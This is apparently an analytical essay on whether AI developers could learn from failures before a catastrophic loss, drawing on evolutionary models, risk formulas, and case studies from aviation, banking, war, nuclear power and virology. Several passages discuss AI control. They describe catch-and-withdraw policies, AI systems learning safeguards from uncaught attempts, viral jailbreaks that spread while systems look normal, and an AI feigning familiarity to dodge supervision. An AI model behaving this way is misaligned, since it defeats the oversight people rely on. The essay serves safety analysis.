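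So dividing a population into groups doesn't protect it if the groups share too much. Ten separate AI companies could still resemble one well-mixed site if they all trained their models on one another's outputs. The grid also involves no learning. Groups die and others replace them, and the Price example suggests that this process would improve an industry with only a handful of members slowly and with heavy losses.

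Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann (2002), in *Evolutionary suicide and evolution of dispersal in structured metapopulations*, asked when a metapopulation, a set of local populations connected by migration, would destroy itself. In their model, the metapopulation occupies a very large number of habitat patches. A catastrophe kills everything in a patch but leaves the patch habitable, and migrants recolonise it if enough of them survive the journey. The trait that evolves is how readily individuals leave their patch.

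They proved that this trait can evolve to the point of extinction only if the population collapses abruptly at some value of it. If the population instead shrinks smoothly to zero, there are eventually so few residents that a mutant is practically on its own. Only mutants that could sustain a population by themselves then spread, so selection pushes the trait back to safer values. Just before an abrupt collapse, there are still enough residents to support a mutant that could never survive alone, and its spread makes the whole population collapse.

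Evolutionary suicide in this model requires an abrupt collapse, but an abrupt collapse doesn't guarantee it. This result depends on having only one species. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* describes a predator that evolves across a smooth boundary. A competing species can then move in and cause the abrupt collapse.

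Fewer catastrophes can sometimes be worse. Gyllenberg and colleagues modelled a species whose local populations shrink if they become too small, for example because individuals can't find mates. When catastrophes are rare, individuals usually do better by staying at home, because migrants may die on the way. Migration therefore declines over the generations until too few migrants arrive to re-establish a population in an empty patch. Every patch suffers a catastrophe sooner or later, so the whole metapopulation dies out. Each catastrophe is local, and the global loss comes from repeated failure to recover. With no catastrophes at all, the same species could stop migrating and survive.

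This resembles the argument by Cappelen and colleagues that preventing small failures can make things worse, but it supports a different remedy. The metapopulation lacks migration, and more catastrophes would help only by making migration worthwhile again. People can deliberately maintain their capacity to recover, even when no recent disaster has made it worthwhile. AI developers would make a comparable mistake if they stopped funding incident reporting or independent backups after several quiet years.

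Unlike microbes and migrating animals, a developer can also send others a report of its failure without sending them the model that failed. A migrant that recolonizes an empty patch brings its genes with it, including any harmful ones.

All of this is theoretical for AI and largely theoretical for biology. Evolutionary suicide occurs in many ecological models, but few biologists have looked for it in the field or the laboratory.

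### A race between learning and global loss

In the microbe and patch models, the only response to a failure is that others move into the gap. A different calculation shows what happens if people can learn and stop. Each time AI systems express a harmful disposition, let

- g be the probability that the loss is global,
- v be the probability that the loss is local and visible to other developers, and
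- L be the probability that a visible local loss leads people to end the danger.

In all other cases the danger continues. The failure may have been hidden, or people may have noticed it and done too little. Call the overall chance of a global loss P. The next expression causes a global loss with probability g and leads to a lasting remedy with probability vL. Otherwise everyone is back where they started, facing the same chance P as before. So

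P = g + (1 − g − vL) × P,

which gives

P = g/(g + vL).

The table uses a 1% chance of global loss at each expression. Its values are illustrative, since nobody has measured g, v or L for AI.

| Chance that a loss is local and visible (v) | Chance that a visible loss ends the danger (L) | Chance of global loss before people learn |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 10% | 17% |
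| 5% | 50% | 29% |
| 5% | 10% | 67% |

The risk per expression is the same in every row. Learning helps by reducing how many times people run that risk. The average number of expressions before the race ends in either outcome is 1/(g + vL), which is about 4 in the second row and 67 in the last.

The formula depends on visibility and learning only through their product, so halving the number of visible losses is as harmful as halving the chance of learning from each one. A developer that conceals its failures can undo the benefit of other developers' diligence.

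The formula doesn't include the number of months between expressions. A longer gap postpones a global loss, but it makes that loss less likely only if it raises L.

The formula probably underestimates the chance of global loss by holding g constant, because more capable AI systems could do more damage. If g started at 1% and doubled with each expression until it reached 50%, the chance of global loss in the second row would be about 21% instead of 3.8%. If the first expression is certain to be global, g and P are both 1, however well people would have learned from a smaller failure.

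*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) derives a special case of the formula for a single developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The risk from a group of AI systems depends partly on whether the developer catches a failed attempt and responds. The obvious estimate for n systems, each with an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which leaves this possibility out. For 100 systems with a probability of 1% each, it gives 63%.

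They therefore consider a deliberately extreme response policy, which they call "one and done". If the developer observes one clear and competent attempt at catastrophe, it withdraws all its AI systems until it has a newly approved safety case. A catastrophe then happens only if some attempt succeeds before the developer catches any. Treating attempts as independent, they put the probability of this, once an attempt has been made, at

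P(succeeds)/[P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

This is the race formula with L equal to 1, as in the first row of the table. Testers could estimate both probabilities by having AI systems try their best strategies in a mock environment and counting how often the systems succeed and how often they get caught.

Clymer and colleagues expect real policies to be less drastic. A developer might withdraw only some of its systems, or spend more on monitoring. They also warn that attempts are not really independent, because AI systems that fail without getting caught may learn how the safeguards work and do better next time. They suggest giving the systems some practice attempts before measuring the success rate. In terms of the race, a hidden failure is then worse than no failure, because only the AI systems learn from it.

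A single developer can adopt "one and done" on its own, but it can't withdraw its competitors' models. Suppose that ten developers' models share the dangerous disposition, that each developer has a 90% chance of acting on a visible failure, and that the danger ends only if all ten act. If they decide independently, all ten act 35% of the time. With g at 1% and v at 50%, the chance of global loss is then 5.4%, compared with 2.0% when a response is certain. The assumption that all ten must act is too harsh, since nine careful developers would be better than none. A fuller model would let g fall as each developer acted.

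### Failures with a shared cause

The race also assumes that failures happen one at a time, with an interval in which to learn from each.

In a simple model, five safeguards each fail in 10% of periods, and people can recover as long as at least one is working. If the failures are independent, all five fail together with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 periods. If half of each safeguard's failures instead come from a single cause that disables all five, that cause occurs in 5% of periods. All five then fail together about 5% of the time, or 5,000 times as often.

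Nobody could discover the shared cause by testing one safeguard alone, because each still fails one time in ten. The system's overall record would even look reassuring, since at least one safeguard fails in about 28% of periods, compared with 41% when failures are independent. The figure is lower because some of the failures now coincide. Periods in which only some safeguards fail, which people could survive and learn from, drop from 41% to about 23%, while disasters in which all of them fail become far more common.

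Even if a shared cause accounted for only 1% of each safeguard's failures, all five would still fail together about once in 1,000 periods. People who rely on several AI systems to check one another therefore need evidence about how those systems fail together, such as the tests of similarity between different developers' models, as well as evidence that each system rarely fails.

Copies of one model share far more than 1% of their possible causes of failure. Lo and Zhao note that OpenAI reported running about 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. When agents share model weights, training data and infrastructure, a fault in any of these may make them all fail. Clymer and colleagues also discuss jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) that spread from one AI system to another like a computer virus. The most dangerous jailbreaks would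 leave infected systems behaving normally for a while, and so spread before anyone noticed. Possible defences include monitoring communication between systems, quarantining those that misbehave, and ensuring that systems have different weaknesses.

Lo and Zhao's evolutionary model shows why average growth is a poor guide to survival when a shared failure can be final. For example, a family of AI models might grow by half in each training cycle unless a shock, which has a 2% chance of occurring in any cycle, wipes it out. Its expected growth would be 47% per cycle, but it would have only a 13% chance of lasting 100 cycles. It would eventually die out with certainty, because the shock eliminates the whole family however large it has grown.

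In one model, AI systems need people to restore them after a shock, and people may prefer to restore those that have been helpful. Helpfulness then works as a kind of insurance. Selection can favour a family of models that is sometimes helpful and sometimes self-serving, even though helping slows its growth in normal times. Mixing the two behaviours protects the family only if its copies behave independently, rather than all doing the same thing in each cycle.

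Rare shocks give AI systems only a weak incentive to help people. In the version of the model where people offer restoration but no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is at most p/c, where p is the chance of a shock in each cycle and c is the fraction of its resources that an AI system gives up by helping. If the chance of a shock is one in 50 and helping takes one fifth of a system's resources, that share is at most 10%, even if people never misjudge which systems have helped them and the systems can't restore themselves. The incentive also depends on people still being able to restore systems after the shock, so a shock that was global for humans would leave nobody to reward helpful behaviour.

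### Learning safely by asking for help

If some mistakes are final, a learner can't simply try everything to see what works. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent must choose between two actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Nothing indicates which is which, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any error.

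Plaut and colleagues instead give the agent a mentor. At each step, the agent observes its situation and may ask the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent starts with no knowledge, is never reset, and never sees its rewards. Its regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, minus what the agent earned.

The method combines an ordinary learning algorithm with a test of familiarity. The algorithm proposes an action, and the agent takes it only if the mentor has already taken that action in a sufficiently similar situation. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor. This keeps the agent safe because a mistake in a familiar situation can add only a small chance of disaster, and the definition of "familiar" is stricter for longer tasks. The number of mistakes grows slowly enough that the total extra chance of disaster, compared with the mentor's, shrinks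 towards zero as the task gets longer.

Their main theorem states that over T steps, both the regret and the number of requests for help grow no faster than roughly

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. The letter n stands for the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Since the exponent is less than 1, the average regret per step and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks both tend to zero. In the long run, the agent does almost as well as the mentor and hardly ever needs to ask. Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier proof that this is possible in an unfamiliar and unbounded environment where errors may be permanent.

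The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. Over a million steps, again leaving out constants, the formula allows the agent to ask for help on about 3% of steps if n is 1, but about 53% if n is 10. A realistic description of an AI system's circumstances would need many more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

The theorem also rests on assumptions that are hardest to meet in the cases that worry people most.

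- A competent mentor is available. The agent learns to do nearly as well as the mentor, so it inherits any fatal error the mentor would make. A surgeon can supervise an AI surgeon, but nobody has experience of controlling AI systems that could disempower everyone.
- An action that the mentor considers right in one situation is almost as safe in similar ones, and the agent can measure similarity perfectly. This would fail if a model behaved well until it could win and then turned on people, because the situations just before and just after that point might look almost identical. Plaut and colleagues would answer that a good description of the two situations should place them far apart. That is true, but writing such a description requires knowing about the danger already.
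- The agent can observe everything relevant about its situation. Developers can't directly observe their models' dispositions.
- The mentor's way of choosing actions belongs to a known and sufficiently simple class.

The problem setup also assumes that the agent follows the algorithm. A developer could follow it by pausing and asking for advice whenever its models encountered unfamiliar situations. An AI system with its own aims might claim that a situation was familiar in order to avoid supervision.

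The model also leaves out learning from mistakes that are bad but not fatal, which Plaut and colleagues defer to future work. They give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning. They don't model learning from somebody else's fatal mistake either, although such learning could partly replace the mentor.

Suppose ten developers each face the same "Heaven or Hell" choice, where the wrong action destroys only the developer that takes it. If they choose one after another and can see what happened to those before them, at most one is destroyed, and half the time none is. If they all choose at once, independently and at random, five are destroyed on average, though the chance that all ten are destroyed is 1 in 1,024. If they choose at once and all copy the same design, the average is still five, but either all ten survive or all ten are destroyed, with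 equal probability.

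## Historical cases of final losses that others could learn from

When developers face the same potentially fatal choice one after another, the later ones are much safer if they can see what destroyed the first to fail. In practice, survivors rarely see the cause so clearly. After an aircraft crashes or a bank collapses, someone has to work out why, and then other firms have to accept that the same thing could happen to them.

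The cases below include one example at each level: an aircraft, a bank, a country, and a reactor whose fallout crossed borders. They also include a warning that stalled and two releases of a virus. Most are famous and most led to a public inquiry, which makes them easy to study but unrepresentative. Losses that nobody noticed have no inquiry, so a list like this makes learning look more common than it is. A case also can't show what other firms would have done without the loss. Cases can show how a lesson spreads and where it stops spreading, but measuring average effects across many firms requires statistics.

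| Loss | Time until outsiders had a good account of the cause | Changes elsewhere, and time since the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Comet airliner off Elba, January 1954 | 5 months | British rules on testing cabins, 2½ years |
| Barings bank, February 1995 | 5 months | International guidance on banks' internal controls, 3½ years |
| Fall of France, June 1940 | Almost none, in outline | US peacetime conscription, 3 months |
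| Three Mile Island reactor, March 1979 | 7 months | A US industry body to share lessons, 9 months |
| Chernobyl reactor, April 1986 | 4 months for a first account, over 6 years for a corrected one | Two treaties, 5 months; a world association of operators, 3 years |

### The Comet and its rivals

The British-built de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers in May 1952. Three Comets later broke up in the air: one in a storm near Calcutta in May 1953, one off the Italian island of Elba in January 1954, and one near Naples that April. All 99 people on the three planes died.

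De Havilland at first had to guess at the cause of the Elba crash. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how the company modified the grounded fleet to deal with every cause its engineers could imagine, including engine fires and metal fatigue in the wings, but they didn't think of fatigue in the cabin. Comets went back into service on 23 March 1954, and the Naples crash came 16 days later.

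Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory at Farnborough, then put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank and repeatedly pumped water into the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of flight. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After about 1,830 more simulated flights in the tank, the cabin burst at the corner of an escape hatch. The searchers off Elba then knew what to look for, and they soon recovered a piece of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue at the edge of a window for a radio aerial. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* points out that neither failure started at a passenger window, although many people still blame the Comet's square windows.

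De Havilland's own test cabin lasted for 16,000 cycles, while the Elba aircraft failed after 1,290 flights. The test cabin lasted longer largely because engineers had pumped it up to twice its working pressure to prove its strength before they tested it for fatigue. The extra pressure permanently stretched the metal at the most highly stressed corners, which relieved the stress there in later cycles. No aircraft in service had been pressurized this way, so the strength test hid the weakness that the fatigue test was supposed to find. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they test a different version of a model from the one that customers use.

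The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) blamed nobody. De Havilland had followed what was then good practice and had designed the cabin to withstand more pressure than the rules required. The court suggested that manufacturers would probably need to test two complete cabins in future, one for strength and one for fatigue. From July 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests.

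According to Aerossurance, De Havilland published the findings in its company magazine and discussed them with organisations abroad. *Pressure‐cabin Fatigue* (Walker, 1956) described the Farnborough test methods for other engineers.

Rival manufacturers did more than copy the tests. De Havilland had designed the Comet on the "safe-life" principle, under which parts should last a set number of flights without cracking. Boeing designed its 707 to be "fail-safe", so that if cracks appeared, the surrounding structure would carry the load until an inspector found them. James Maclin, a Boeing engineer, describes in *Performance of Fuselage Pressure Structure* how the company dropped guillotine blades into pressurised test panels. Some early designs flew apart, but later ones with metal straps to stop a tear from spreading survived.

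Boeing also used these tests to sell aircraft. In *Operation Guillotine*, a film for airline customers, two blades destroy a conventional fuselage, while a 707 fuselage pierced by five blades only leaks air. A company has a strong reason to learn from a competitor's disaster if customers can see the resulting improvement and will pay for it.

It is hard to say how much of this Boeing owed to the Comet. The 707's prototype flew in July 1954, before the court of inquiry sat, and Maclin credits only the industry's experience at the time. But de Havilland's chief test pilot, John Cunningham, recalled people from Boeing and Douglas privately admitting that they would have had the same accidents if de Havilland hadn't had them first. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) concludes that the Comet investigations fundamentally changed how engineers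 designed airliners against fatigue, though it also mentions other experience.

Boeing used the Comet's lesson in new designs, but nobody applied it to the company's B-47 bombers, which were already flying. Between 13 March and 10 April 1958, metal fatigue destroyed four of them. The US Air Force had accepted the B-47 in the early 1950s on the basis of strength tests alone, and nobody had tested it for fatigue since. Boeing and the Air Force then had to inspect and repair more than 1,600 bombers, which took until June 1959. An AI developer leaves the same gap if it only changes how it trains its next model while customers keep using the current one.

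### Barings and other banks

Barings, a London merchant bank founded in 1762, went into administration on 26 February 1995. Nick Leeson, a trader at its Singapore subsidiary, had lost more than the bank's capital on futures and options. Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* puts the loss at £827 million on 27 February and £927 million once the positions were closed, with a quarter of the total coming on a single day. The Bank of England tried to arrange a rescue, but nobody would take on losses of unknown size. The Dutch group ING then bought the business for £1. The shareholders' loss was final, though many staff and customers carried on under the new owner.

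Barings collapsed mainly because Leeson ran both the trading desk and the office that recorded and settled its trades, so he could hide his losses. The bank's internal auditors had pointed out this weakness in August 1994, but managers hadn't fixed it. The British government published the official inquiry's report in full on 18 July 1995. The Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, told the House of Commons that Parliament should have all the detail so that it could consider the lessons properly (Hansard, 1995). Three days later, in a House of Lords debate, Lord Eatwell listed concealed trading and "a total management failure at Barings" among the causes (Hansard, 1995).

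Financial regulators in several countries responded quickly to the Barings collapse. Officials from 16 countries met at Windsor in May 1995 and agreed to share more information about large positions on futures exchanges. By November, the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) had set out the lessons for supervisors. In 1998 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, issued guidance on internal controls that stressed the separation of duties. In 2004 it added a requirement that banks hold capital against losses from fraud, error and failed systems.

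Changes at the other banks are much harder to establish, because banks rarely publish their internal controls. Later scandals give some indirect evidence. In September 1995, Daiwa Bank of Japan revealed that a trader in New York who also handled back-office work had hidden losses of $1.1 billion. He had started in the 1980s, so this doesn't show that Daiwa ignored Barings. But the bank learned of the losses from his written confession that July, not from any check it made after Barings fell.

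Allied Irish Banks discovered a hidden loss of $691 million at an American subsidiary in 2002, and the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion in 2008. Jérôme Kerviel, the trader in the French case, did not settle his own trades, but he had worked in the departments that checked trades and knew how to evade their checks. Separating trading from settlement blocked the method Leeson had used, but other methods remained, especially for someone who understood the safeguards.

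Barings also shows that a correct and public account of a failure may not be enough to make others fix the same weakness. An airline can look at the results of a fuselage test, but bank customers have no comparable way to see whether a bank keeps its traders away from its records. A bank that improves its controls therefore gets little credit for it until something goes wrong at another bank.

### The fall of France and American rearmament

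Germany invaded France in May 1940. According to *The Nazis Take Paris* (Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, 2013), the Germans defeated the French army in six weeks and took almost two million prisoners. France signed an armistice on 22 June. Allied armies liberated the country in 1944, but the Third Republic, its system of government since 1870, never returned.

When France fell in 1940, officials in Washington could see the loss without an inquiry. American planners had relied on the British and French navies to keep Germany out of the Atlantic, and that spring they thought the two allies were catching up with Germany's military strength. The defeat overturned both assumptions. According to an account of Michael Neiberg's history *When France Fell*, US Secretary of War Henry Stimson later called it the "most shocking single event" of the war.

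The United States acted within weeks. The army set up an Armored Force on 10 July, after seeing what massed German tanks could do. On 19 July, President Franklin Roosevelt signed a law to enlarge the navy by about 70%. *Crisis of 1940*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, reports that on 27 August Congress allowed the government to call up the National Guard and the army's reserves, and that on 14 September it passed the country's first peacetime conscription law. The aim was an army of 1.4 million by July 1941, up from about 190,000 regular soldiers in 1939.

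The idea of a navy that could fight in both oceans at once predated the fall of France. EBSCO's *United States Begins Building a Two-Ocean Navy* traces it to the late 1930s, when Japanese victories and German rearmament were already causing alarm. France's defeat removed much of the political resistance to paying for such a navy. An AI failure might similarly lead governments or developers to adopt measures that specialists had already worked out.

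The United States had time to learn from the French defeat because the Atlantic separated it from Germany. A battleship or an aircraft carrier took more than three years to build, so most of the large ships ordered in the summer of 1940 could not have helped if the United States had gone to war that year. Many were still under construction even when it entered the war in December 1941. Belgium and the Netherlands could learn nothing useful from the French defeat because Germany had attacked them on the same day as France.

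Urgency also produced some poor decisions. The account of Neiberg's book says "panic and moral ineptitude" marked American policy towards defeated France. The US government spied on people at home to find enemy sympathisers, and its dealings with the collaborationist Vichy regime nearly ruined its alliance with Britain. Outsiders who act quickly out of fear may take unwise measures along with sensible ones.

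### A warning that never reached Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, the water supply to the steam generators failed at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which was new and still working up to full power. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but the valve then stuck open and cooling water escaped. The plant suffered no permanent loss, which may be one reason so few people learned from the accident.

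The operators judged the amount of water in the reactor by the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser. That level was rising even as water escaped, because steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water into the tank. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill up, so they cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open and shut off the line. The fuel survived because the reactor had been running at only about 9% of full power. The shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

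On 28 March 1979, the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Jack Devanney, in *A Little Background*, describes its reactor as nearly identical to the one at Davis-Besse. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both. This time the reactor was close to full power and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. About half of the core melted, and the reactor never ran again. John Kemeny, who chaired the commission that President Jimmy Carter appointed to investigate, describes the initial fault as unimportant in itself in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (1979).

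Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had understood the danger more than a year earlier. In November 1977, Joseph Kelly suggested that the company give its customers clearer instructions about when to leave the emergency cooling on. J. F. Walters, a colleague who dealt with customers, replied that the Davis-Besse operators had acted correctly. In February 1978, Bert Dunn wrote two memos warning that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core and damage the fuel.

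Walters's department was worried about a different danger, that operators who left the pumps running might fill the whole system with water and damage it. In August 1978, the department's manager asked another part of the company about this but never got a proper answer. The company sent the instructions to customers only after the accident at Three Mile Island. The memos became exhibits at the hearings of the Kemeny Commission (1979), where Dunn and Walters both testified.

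The warning could stall without anyone hiding anything because the engineers who understood the problem couldn't write to customers themselves, and the people who could thought it was still an open technical question. Since Davis-Besse had suffered no serious damage, nobody outside the company was demanding an answer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also knew about the event but didn't warn other plants that operators might turn off the cooling. The NRC's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* records July 1979 newspaper reports that the supplier's findings might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, or made it much less serious, if other plants had received them in time.

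The Kemeny Commission recommended that the industry collect and study its operating experience systematically. In December 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Its staff read reports of incidents at every plant, pick out those that could matter elsewhere and send the other plants recommendations. Teams that include people from other utilities then visit each plant to check what it has done. Under this system, a memo like Dunn's would not depend on a single supplier's customer service department.

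The utilities agreed to INPO's inspections partly because they expected another serious accident to turn the public against them all. INPO's assessments also affect what plants pay for insurance. INPO keeps the assessments confidential so that staff will speak freely to inspectors, but this makes its work hard for outsiders to check. Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer during the 1980s, but the NRC tightened its rules over the same period, so we can't credit INPO with the whole decline.

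In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. They were inspecting the lid because staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina had found cracks in similar parts in 2001, and the NRC had asked other plants to look for them. Another plant's experience therefore led to the discovery, but neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the corrosion during the years it was developing.

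### Chernobyl and the duty to tell others

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were running a safety test on its fourth reactor. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. The control rods had graphite sections at their ends, which briefly increased the nuclear reaction at the bottom of the core as the rods started to move in. About 30 workers and firefighters died within a few months, and the nearby town of Pripyat, once home to almost 50,000 people, remains abandoned. Fallout spread across Europe, and the last British restrictions on moving sheep from contaminated farms ended only in 2012.

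Other countries learned of the Chernobyl accident by chance on 28 April 1986, when radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. That evening the Soviet government admitted that there had been an accident. In August, Soviet experts gave a long and unexpectedly frank account to an international meeting in Vienna, but they put most of the blame on the operators, and most foreign specialists accepted this for several years. In 1992, the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers revised their earlier report and gave far more weight to the reactor's design.

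Soviet engineers had seen the problem with the rods in 1983, during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The designers told other plants with the same type of reactor and planned to correct it, but had not done so by 1986, apparently because they thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. As at Davis-Besse, the harmful behaviour had appeared in a mild form at a sister plant, and specialists knew about it. Soviet secrecy made the operators at Chernobyl even less likely to understand what it meant.

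Governments responded to the Soviet Union's silence about the Chernobyl explosion before anyone had a correct account of the accident. On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, they adopted two treaties. One requires a country to promptly notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across its borders, and the other covers requests for help. The notification treaty came into force a month later. It sets no penalty for failing to notify, but radiation is easy to detect, so a government that stays silent risks its neighbours finding out anyway. A developer that stays silent about an AI model's misbehaviour has much less reason to expect that others will find out.

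It took until May 1989, three years after Chernobyl, for nuclear companies from East and West to meet in Moscow and found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which extended INPO's approach to other countries. Its members exchange incident reports and inspect one another's plants. Ten years before WANO was founded, a warning had failed to pass between two American plants with the same supplier. After Chernobyl, Soviet and Western engineers were visiting one another's reactors.

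Most of the technical lessons applied only to reactors of the Chernobyl type. On those still running, Soviet engineers altered the control rods, made the rods drop faster, and changed the fuel and the core to keep the reaction more stable. Most Western reactors did not have these flaws, so their owners had little to copy. Reporting and inspection, however, were useful to operators of every type of reactor.

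### Two viruses that may have escaped from people who studied them

Because a virus can copy itself, a single mistake that lets one escape from a laboratory can go on causing harm far from where it happened, whereas the loss of a Comet airliner could not make other airliners crash.

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) killed nearly 800 people in 2003 before health authorities stopped it. The virus then escaped from laboratories at least three times. A student in Singapore caught it in September 2003, a researcher in Taiwan that December, and two researchers at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing in the spring of 2004. Nobody else fell ill in Singapore or Taiwan. In Beijing, one of the researchers infected her nurse and her mother, who died, and the outbreak reached nine cases. Officials traced and isolated hundreds of contacts, and in May the World Health Organization announced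 that the chain of infection had been broken.

Investigators found that staff in Beijing had worked in an ordinary laboratory with virus they wrongly believed they had killed. The institute closed, senior officials lost their posts, and in November 2004 China issued national rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The earlier escapes had been public knowledge for months, and the World Health Organization had already urged laboratories to take more care, but this did not prevent the accident at the Beijing institute.

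The influenza virus of 1977 appeared in northern China in May, reached the Soviet Union by November, and had spread to many other countries by early 1978. It was an H1N1 virus, a type that had vanished from the human population in 1957. People under about 25 had no immunity to it, so it mostly affected the young. The outbreak was fairly mild for a pandemic, but its spread could not be reversed, and the virus's descendants circulated every year until another H1N1 virus replaced them in 2009.

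Geneticists soon noticed that the virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza changes constantly as it passes from person to person, so this strain had probably spent most of the intervening years in a freezer. Some scientists suspect a laboratory accident. Others think a vaccine trial with live virus is more likely, partly because the first outbreaks appeared in several places at almost the same time. A few have suggested that the virus survived naturally, for example in ice. Chinese and Soviet scientists denied that their laboratories were responsible. The cause is still unsettled, so no institution has had to correct whatever mistake it made.

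SARS was much deadlier than the 1977 influenza and escaped from laboratories repeatedly, yet every laboratory outbreak stayed small. The main difference was how the two diseases spread. People with SARS are most infectious when they are already seriously ill, often in hospital, so doctors can find and isolate them in time. People with influenza can pass it on before they have any symptoms.

Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters more than the size of the first mistake. Let each infected person infect R others on average. If isolation keeps R below 1, an outbreak that starts with n people will infect about

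n/(1 − R)

people in total before it dies out. With R at 0.5, two initial infections lead to about four cases, and twenty lead to about forty. Ten times the initial error does ten times the harm, and the failure stays local either way.

If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of people to infect. For illustration, if R is 1.5 and each round of infection takes three days, a single chain that survives its first few rounds would produce nearly 200,000 new cases in its thirtieth round, after three months. Starting with ten times as many infections would bring the outbreak to the same size only about 17 days sooner. A larger release is also more likely to take hold, because early chains often die out by chance.

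If the 1977 virus came from a vaccine trial, thousands of people may have received it at once, and the initial error would have been far larger than the one in Beijing, so the comparison is imperfect. But even a large trial could not have caused a pandemic if isolating cases had been enough to contain the virus. For AI agents that can copy themselves or recruit others, the equivalent of R is the number of further systems each compromised system reaches before people cut it off.

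## Statistical studies of learning from other firms' failures

Management researchers measure how much firms usually learn from one another by studying whole industries. They count failures over many years and check whether firms do better afterwards than they otherwise would have. Much of this research is about how firms learn from their own failures. Fewer studies test whether firms learn from other firms' failures, and very few cover failures that destroyed the firm.

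### Banks that failed and banks that nearly did

A bank's collapse is final for its owners, but its competitors can still learn from it. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied whether US commercial banks were more likely to survive after other banks had failed or come close to failing. They also counted failures and near-failures among thrifts, savings institutions that mainly make home loans. Nearby failures and near-failures improved a bank's chances of survival more than distant ones did, presumably because bankers can find out more about a neighbour's troubles and the lessons are more likely to fit their own market.

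Banks learned more from other banks' near-failures than from their failures. A likely reason is that a bank that recovers shows others a remedy as well as a mistake, and its managers are still around to describe both. Among thrifts, failures and near-failures had the same effect.

A bank's failure removes a competitor, which helps neighbouring banks even if they learn nothing from it. But a near-failure leaves the competitor in business, so reduced competition can't easily explain why near-failures helped more than failures did.

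Knott and Posen (2005), in *Is failure good?*, studied costs instead of survival. They asked whether the effort put into new firms is wasted, given that some 80% to 90% of them eventually fail. In banking, they found that failed firms substantially reduced the industry's costs, on average by more than the new firms had spent.

This result is weak evidence that survivors learn from mistakes, though it is good news for the economy. The University of Michigan's *Business failures good for the economy* gives two explanations for it. Extra competitors squeeze profit margins, which pushes established firms to cut costs, and survivors absorb knowledge that the failed firms produced. Posen's examples include improvements in suppliers' technology and the training of employees, and he says that such knowledge spreads even when no firm fails. Most of it seems to be about how to run a bank rather than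 what causes one to fail. When an AI developer closes, its former staff might likewise take useful techniques to their next employer, along with the training methods that made its models dangerous.

### Accidents that firms survived

A rocket company usually survives a failed launch, so researchers can study the same organisation before and after the failure. In *Failing to learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) analysed orbital launches around the world from 1957 to 2004. They found that organisations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that knowledge from failures faded more slowly. Launches are a favourable case because their failures are prominent and hard to conceal (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

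Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, examined 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997. They wanted to know whether airlines learn more from errors with many different causes or from errors that resemble one another. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured their variety as

variety = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ,

where Pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An airline whose errors all have the same cause scores 0. One with four equally common causes scores ln 4, or about 1.39.

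Airlines whose past errors were more varied had fewer accidents and incidents. The average airline had about four per 100,000 departures, and an airline whose errors over the previous three years were one standard deviation more varied than average had about 1.7 fewer. The number of past errors mattered much less. An airline with one standard deviation more of them, or about five, had an estimated 0.2 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. Repeated errors of one type didn't make that type rarer, except in accidents with a single cause.

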